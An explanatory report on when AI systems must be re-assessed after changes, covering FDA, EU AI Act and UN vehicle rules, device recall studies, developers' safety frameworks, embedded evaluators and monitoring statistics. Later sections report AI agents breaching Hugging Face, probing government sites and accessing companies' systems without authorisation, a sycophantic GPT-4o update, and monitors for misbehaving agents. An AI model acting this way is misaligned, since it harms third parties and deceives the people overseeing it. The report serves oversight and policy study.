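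A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must file a new submission. Releasing a significant change in breach of the plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seize it.

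Under this scheme, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. FDA has approved the method but does not review each result before release. The duty to file is also the manufacturer's, so a clinic does not have to file when it starts using the software on a group of patients missing from the tests. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will monitor performance in use and whether they can return to an earlier version. But if accuracy falls because the patients have changed, the rules on modifications do not require a new submission, because nobody has modified the device.

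### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes these as systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, or systems that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants belongs to the second group. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

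The *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment* before putting the system on the market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

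Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for office jobs. In the first assessment, it documents that it will retrain the model every three months on recent applications, within stated limits on accuracy. Those updates do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The Act treats systems that continue to learn in use the same way, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. The company needs a new assessment if it later adds an input it had not planned, such as applicants' social media posts, and the change affects compliance. It also needs one if it starts to market the software for deciding which employees to dismiss.

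This resembles FDA's scheme but has less outside control. Providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and no regulator has to approve the list of foreseen changes before the system goes on sale. A provider could write a vague entry such as "retraining to maintain performance" and later claim that it covers almost any new version. The authorities can challenge that claim, but only afterwards.

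### Who becomes the provider after a change

A customer or distributor can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, this happens when a company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

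Suppose an employer buys a program that sorts customers' emails by topic, and its personnel department starts using it to separate promising job applications from unpromising ones. Although the program is unchanged, the employer has made it a high-risk system and become its provider, so the employer must carry out the conformity assessment. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it generally has to supply the information the employer needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the program into a high-risk system.

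The Act therefore applies to whoever changes the use, whereas FDA's rules on submissions apply only to the manufacturer. It still relies on the personnel department to realise that its change has legal consequences. The provider's wording of the intended purpose also matters, much as the wording of the first approval did for the autonomous drone. If the stated purpose is as broad as "ranking applicants for any job in any country", an employer can hardly depart from it.

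### When the EU rules will apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products by 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed to link the dates to the availability of technical standards and guidance, but legislators chose fixed dates, as the Brussels think tank CERRE explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

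In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing its guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists them as planned, along with guidelines on how responsibilities are divided when several companies contribute to a system. By then the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, with comments open until 23 June. The guidelines on modification will matter more for re-testing, because the Act does not specify, for example, how much a change must affect accuracy to count as substantial.

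Systems already on the market stay outside the Act's high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them after the deadline. The Act's 2024 text refers to "significant changes in their designs". HumanXAI (2026) reports critics' concern that this exemption rewards companies for releasing products early. It could also discourage repairs. If a company's old hiring tool has become less accurate, a major redesign could fix it but would also bring it under the high-risk rules, which the company could avoid by leaving the tool alone.

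### Software updates and vehicle type approval

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a model. An authority examines representative vehicles and approves the design, and the approval covers every vehicle of that type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 2021, applies to software updates made after this approval. As the software company itemis explains, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the type approval, including updates installed in a workshop and those sent wirelessly.

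The assessment depends on whether the update would make the approval documents inaccurate, whether the existing test results would still cover the vehicle, and whether new or altered functions would affect the approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must extend it or get a new one. For cars already on the road, national registration law also matters, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

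Suppose a car has a lane-keeping system that uses a learned model to help it steer. An update that changes the colours of the navigation map is routine. An update that lets the car change lanes by itself adds a function that the authority never examined, so the approval needs at least an extension. A retrained model for recognising lane markings is harder to classify. The car does the same things as before, and the documents may need no correction. But the earlier test drives were done with the old model, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether their results still apply to the car.

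Authorities track these changes through a *software identification number*, which the manufacturer assigns to the software relevant to a particular approval. The testing company UL Solutions gives steering software as an example. An inspector can read the number from the car and check whether its software matches an approved configuration. The number changes when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so it may stay the same after a routine update. How to number type approvals after software updates was one of the questions still pending in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

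The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs an extension, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021). The authority therefore has to check the company's procedures even if nothing has gone wrong, but this check does not cover how well its cars now drive.

Under Regulation 156, a software update prompts the question of whether old test results still cover the vehicle. That is the right question for a learned system, but driving conditions can also change while the software stays the same. A car may meet its first heavy snow, or a city may repaint its lane markings in an unfamiliar pattern. Xu's work on seasons and weather suggests that such conditions can disrupt a model's performance, yet the regulation does not require a new assessment when they occur. Recall rules could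 still apply if a safety defect were discovered.

### What recalls of medical devices reveal

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that changing a product casts doubt on its first assessment. Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices provide a rough test of that assumption. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it from the market, so hospitals do not always lose the device.

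*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls by their recorded root cause. The recalls came from a set of 878 AI devices that FDA had cleared by March 2024. Software design caused 68 of the recalls (42%). Causes involving a change to software, manufacturing, suppliers or labelling accounted for only 11 (7%), compared with 5% for 510(k) devices generally.

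The 7% could well be too low. The category "software design" does not show whether a flaw was in the original version or came from an update, and companies were still investigating another 37 recalls. If all 37 involved a change, the share would rise to 30%, which is still a minority of recalls.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a slightly larger sample of 950 devices. Sixty of these (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Four categories of malfunction or hazard accounted for 180 of the events, so at most two were classed as changes after release. Seventy-nine events (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Such early recalls suggest that the faults were there from the start, although some companies may also have issued an update in that first year.

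Better testing before release might have caught some of these faults. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), but they may also have differed from other devices in ways the analysis did not adjust for.

A later study provides some evidence on changes in use. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. They searched safety databases for reports of problems with each device, including usage problems such as failures to use the software as its manufacturer expected. Of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, 12 were recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%).

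Other factors may explain much of that gap, since a device that attracts any kind of complaint is more likely to be recalled. After adjusting for other problems and characteristics, the researchers estimated that usage problems made a recall about 3.3 times as likely at any given time. The plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71, so the effect could be very large or absent. Ren and colleagues suggest that usage problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones. A rule based on software changes would miss that kind of change, but usage problems also include plain misuse.

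They too found that devices with clinical studies were recalled less often (13 of 505, or 2.6%) than devices without them (17 of 218, or 7.8%). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, found that only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with clinical studies had public details of the study design.

| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
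|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |

All three samples come from the FDA's list of AI devices and overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues also count a recall once for each device it affects, so one fault can appear several times. The data end in 2024, before the FDA's final guidance on change plans, and none of the three studies compares devices with and without such a plan. Recall data therefore cannot yet show whether the plans let bad updates through.

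Recalls are also a poor measure of drift. A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and a slow fall in accuracy may look like a run of difficult cases. A company may also fix a fault through an ordinary software update without labeling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues' count excludes such updates.

Even with these gaps, the studies give reason not to rely on change as the only trigger for a new assessment. If most known faults were present at release, a rule that reopens the assessment after an update would come too late to protect patients from faults in the first version. Lee and colleagues suggest that FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirmatory data. Companies would then have to look for faults even when nothing had changed since the tests, as with Kwik's drones. But manufacturers of devices that work well would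 have to collect the data too, and hospitals could lose a useful device if its manufacturer decided the extra study was not worth the cost.

### Changes in software and changes in use

The three regimes are most alike when a manufacturer changes the software and differ most when someone else changes the use.

| What changes | FDA rules on modifications | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | UN Regulation 156 |
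|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer updates the software | New submission if the change is significant and no plan covers it | New assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance | Extension or new approval if the update affects type approval |
| The manufacturer gives the same software a new purpose | New submission if the change is major | New assessment if the new purpose is high-risk | No response without an update |
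| A user gives the same software a new purpose | No submission from the user | The user can become the provider and have to assess it | No response |
| The surroundings change, but the software and purpose do not | No new submission for this reason alone | No new assessment for this reason alone | No response |

Someone may still have to act in the case described in the last row. The AI Act, for instance, will require providers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents. But monitoring leads to a new assessment only if someone recognises that the results have changed and decides to act.

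Suppose a user moves a civilian version of the vehicle detector to the quiet town, where most of its alerts are wrong. Neither an update-based rule like Regulation 156 nor FDA's rules on modifications would require a new assessment, because the manufacturer has changed nothing. The AI Act might require one if the detector were a high-risk system and its documented purpose were narrow enough to exclude the town. The American directive on autonomous weapons is clearer, because it lists a substantially different operational environment as a reason in its own right for a new approval.

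## When do AI developers evaluate a released model again?

An army can approve a drone only for "open desert" because it knows what the drone is for. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of uses, because customers use the same model to write code, summarise contracts and answer patients' questions. Suppose a pharmacy chain buys access to a model to answer customers' questions about opening hours. A year later, its engineers connect the model to patients' records and let it order repeat prescriptions. The model is the same, but its mistakes can now put someone in hospital, and the developer may never learn of the new use.

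Developers can see only part of how people use their models. They write usage policies and can search their own logs for abuse, but a log of requests doesn't show what a customer, such as a pharmacy, does with the answers. A customer who runs a downloadable model on its own computers may send no logs at all. The leading developers have therefore based their rules for re-evaluation mainly on whether a model has become capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, which they can measure themselves.

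### The triggers in four frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, last revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. Under this version, 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, including those unchanged since the previous report. It presents test results and safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

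Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, either from automated research or from *misalignment*, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days of the finding. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company reached its conclusion on 10 April, the analysis would be due by 10 May, 70 days after the model went into use.

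OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It can also apply to an old model if OpenAI releases the model's parameters, lets customers retrain it or adds a significant feature, and the earlier reports no longer fit. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document relating its practices to European and Californian law (OpenAI, 2026), but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

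The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, has the longest list of triggers for re-evaluation. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. They send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each such model, and must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

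| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Yes, if significant | Yes, if a danger threshold is plausibly near | Yes, if meaningful or material | Yes, if material |
| Elapsed time | Every 3–6 months | No fixed interval | "Regular", no fixed interval | Every 6 months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions |
| New tools or access | Not by itself | Yes, if earlier reports no longer fit | Only if capability rises | Yes, including changes in how others integrate the model |
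| Incidents | Not by themselves | Not among the listed examples | Monitoring may lead to an update | Yes, including near misses |

The Code also treats developments that cast doubt on earlier tests as a reason to review a model again, so it applies even when only people's knowledge has changed, a case Kwik found missing from most rules. It is less strict about requiring reviews simply because time has passed. A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same, whereas each Risk Report still covers Claude models that haven't changed.

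Almost every entry in the table depends on whether the developer judges a gain to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", usually from tests that it designed and ran. The pharmacy's new prescription service could count as a material change in use under the Code, but the developer would have to hear of it first. It would probably not count under the three companies' own frameworks, because a wrong prescription is not the kind of catastrophe they cover.

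### What recent revisions removed

All three companies originally tied new evaluations to a set increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate after a sixfold one. None of those figures remains as a trigger in the texts described above.

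The loss of the old compute-based triggers matters more when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the old triggers would require a new evaluation about every four months at OpenAI, eight at Anthropic and ten at Google DeepMind. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9) and each interval would halve. An interval set in months would not change. Anthropic's rule on significantly more capable models could fill part of that gap, but someone at the company has to decide that the rule applies.

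The companies had practical reasons for the changes. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That argument is plausible and the delay was trivial, but the company that missed the deadline also judged the lapse harmless and set the new deadline.

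A larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will determine how fast AI develops.

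OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The collective problem is real, but both exceptions make a re-test matter less. A developer could find that a model had crossed a threshold and go ahead anyway because of what another company had done.

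The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new text for covering misaligned models used inside the company, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Ten days after the revision, OpenAI finished releasing a faulty update that flattered people.

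### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness, along with safety tests for harmful answers. Experienced staff also tested the model by hand. In an *A/B test*, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. The automated results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test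 that measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the positive results.

Those signals shared a flaw. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The A/B test also measured whether users liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

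Within days, users noticed that the model praised poor ideas. OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

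OpenAI then changed its launch checks in several ways:

- it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good;
- it would add tests for sycophancy to the process;
- it would give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand;
- some users could opt in to try a version before its general release;
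- it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The company also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Two of the reasons for testing again therefore applied at once, because the developer had changed the model and users had changed what they used it for. The new use made flattery more dangerous than it would have been in a tool for writing code. The updated model could have passed a regression test on the old tasks, since it worked well on those.

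The quick return to the old version is good evidence for keeping one available, but weaker evidence that developers can rely on complaints to tell them when to evaluate a model again. Flattery is easy to see in a screenshot and funny enough to share, and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. If an update had made it slightly worse at spotting drug interactions, few users of the pharmacy's service would have noticed.

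### Pauses after incidents in 2026

Developers also run models inside their own companies, often as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, then restored limited access with added monitoring.

If the model is restarted only under supervision, the developer has to test how often it still misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. A period without alerts is, on its own, weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose the model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor catches 80% of those cases. After 2,000 tasks the staff should expect 1.6 alerts on average, but there is about a 20% chance that they will see none. To tell whether the model is safe or they were just lucky, they would have to plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how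 many the monitor catches.

Several of the year's incidents affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was breached from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face therefore could not have learned the cause from OpenAI until a week after the breach ended.

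OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. These measures went well beyond what the listed triggers required, but they came weeks after the event.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations involved went back to April, so the disclosure came three to four months after the earliest of them. In a 31 August post, Anthropic described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

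ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a later admission about the Australian government's Medicare website. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, and hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. The Press Trust of India instead attributed the pause to a separate incident on 20 September. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet examined that figure.

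The EU Code gives signatories five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadline does not make developers check for involvement sooner. The report goes to the regulator rather than the victim, who may still be searching for the cause.

### The case for letting developers set their own triggers

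A developer can act on a result the day it arrives. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The internal evaluations were a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. An outside body probably could not have received the data, repeated the analysis and issued an order in that time.

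Developers also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what is in the training data, which versions failed and which models staff use before the public hears of them. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

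The same knowledge gives developers room to interpret a threshold in their own favour, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves a lot of room. The company counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. The policy classes a model past this point as "highly capable", which can make an outside review of the Risk Report compulsory if the public version leaves out important information.

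Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July 2026. The new wording excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up the research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR, a non-profit group in California that measures what AI models can do, then studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential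 RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Within a week, Anthropic published two statements of its own. On 9 November, it released the *system card* for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that accompanies the model's release, and judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

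None of this shows that Anthropic adjusted the threshold to stay below it. The policy lets the company decide based on expectation alone, and Anthropic used this to declare the threshold met when it could have waited. But a careful outside group thought the company might have been past the threshold since July, and Anthropic didn't announce that it had crossed the threshold until November, five days after METR published. A developer preparing a very large share sale has obvious reasons to prefer the later date, even if those reasons didn't affect the decision.

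### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, after most decisions about it had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident in July, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work itself, but its point about timing is sound, since testing a finished model reveals little about what it did while unfinished.

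In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses.

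By mid-October Anthropic had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The review of the Hugging Face incident supports his objection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

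OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
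| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to staff, which is much more access than a test before release normally allows. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both say it falls short of what Altman pledged, though Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four assessors were good choices. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and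 researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

The choice of interviewees matters because staff may be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

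One useful protection is the right of evaluators to describe what they could not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo negotiated this right for the OpenAI pilot. METR had a similar right in its study of Anthropic, where it could disclose whether the company had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. McCandlish accepted that his company had "redacted a lot" and that this made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions as commercially necessary and argued that the details could also help others speed up their own research. Readers at least know that material is missing, though they can't judge that trade-off without seeing it.

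Publication puts pressure on a developer, but the developer still makes the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

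A stronger arrangement would let evaluators name some of the triggers for re-testing in advance and require the developer to publish a reason whenever it declined to test again. Developers could still move as quickly as they did with Astra, but they could no longer decide alone and after the fact whether a change had been "significant". In November, Amodei (2026) moved some way in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

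Even evaluators with full access would mostly see what happens within the developer. They could examine how OpenAI trained a model and how its staff used it, but the pharmacy's engineers connected the model to patients' records, under a contract the evaluators may never read. The pharmacy knows that the use has changed, and wrong prescriptions would appear there first.

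## How can an operator tell that results in use no longer match the tests?

A pharmacy that finds three wrong prescriptions in a month can tell whether its model has got worse only if it knows how many errors to expect based on the tests and how much the count varies by chance. Monitoring a deployed system means comparing outcomes with a prediction fixed before deployment, because without one, staff can explain away almost any result.

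### Writing the plan before deployment

Suppose the test team for the army's vehicle detector plans its monitoring before the detector goes to the front, and starts by choosing a measure. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, suits analysts who must decide how far to trust an alert. It would be a poor choice if the army mainly feared missed vehicles, because a detector can miss half the military vehicles on a road and still be right almost every time it raises an alert.

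The team then records the expected precision, 90%, and how uncertain that figure is. If it came from 200 test alerts, 180 of them correct, the true precision could be between 85% and 93%. With 2,000 test alerts, the range would shrink to about 89% to 91%, and a month of lower precision in use would be much harder to dismiss.

The team draws 50 alerts a week at random to check, because analysts who reviewed only the odd-looking ones would overestimate the detector's error rate. A reviewer then establishes what each vehicle was, perhaps from sharper images or a patrol's report. The reviewer should do this before seeing the detector's answer, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (*automation bias*).

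Some vehicles will remain unidentified, so the team needs to decide how to count them before it sees the results. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 of the 50 alerts, reject four and cannot settle six. Precision is 91% if the team leaves out the unsettled alerts and 80% if it counts them as wrong. If the team chooses between those figures after seeing them, it can choose whether the detector passes.

The last steps are to set an alarm level and name the person who must respond. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital departments, recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping. For the detector, 40 correct alerts out of 50 could start an investigation, while 30 could require the unit to stop relying on alerts until the team finds the cause. The person responsible needs the authority to order that stop. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance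 in healthcare*, an interview study, is named after the problem of nobody clearly owning this work.

Dolin and colleagues found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after deployment, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

### Forty correct alerts out of fifty

In one week, reviewers find that 40 of the 50 sampled alerts are correct. If precision were still 90%, they would expect 45, give or take about two. The probability of getting 40 or fewer is the sum of the probabilities of every result from 0 to 40:

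P(X ≤ 40) = Σ C(50, x) × 0.9ˣ × 0.1⁵⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 0.025

Here x is the number of correct alerts, and C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the 50 are correct. A working detector would therefore do this badly in about one week in 40, which is unusual enough to justify an investigation. The analysts' earlier rule called for a new evaluation if fewer than eight in ten alerts were correct. It would not trigger here, since 40 out of 50 is exactly eight in ten.

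The 2.5% is the chance of a result of 40 or fewer if the detector is still fine. The chance that the detector is fine, given such a result, also depends on how often such detectors go wrong. Suppose precision is 80% in one week out of 20 and 90% in the rest. A result of 40 or fewer has a 56% chance in a bad week and a 2.5% chance in a good one. Because good weeks are so much more common, only about 54% of these low results would come from bad weeks.

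The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the detector mistakes one bus for a missile launcher and raises eight alerts as the bus drives along the road, that single error can account for most of the shortfall. If the original 90% was measured on 200 alerts, the true figure may always have been 85%. A result of 40 or fewer would then occur about one week in five.

Even a real fall in precision has several possible causes. Each change in the table below would by itself reduce precision to 80%.

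| Situation | Precision | Alerts per 10,000 vehicles | Military share of unflagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90% | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Military share of traffic falls from 20% to 10% | 80% | 1,125 | 1.1% |
| Wrongly flagged civilian vehicles rise from 2.5% to 5.6% | 80% | 2,250 | 2.6% |
| Military vehicles found fall from 90% to 40% | 80% | 1,000 | 13.3% |

If military traffic has halved, the detector works as it did before, and analysts mainly need to know to trust each alert less. If the detector now finds only 40% of military vehicles, the army has a much more serious problem. The 50 reviewed alerts look the same either way. A rise in alerts would suggest more false flags, but the number of alerts roughly halves in both of these cases. To tell the two apart, someone has to check vehicles the detector did not flag.

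### Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

Reviewing alerts takes time, so operators also monitor a system's inputs and outputs. Because they don't need to know the correct answers to do this, they can get a warning on the same day as a change.

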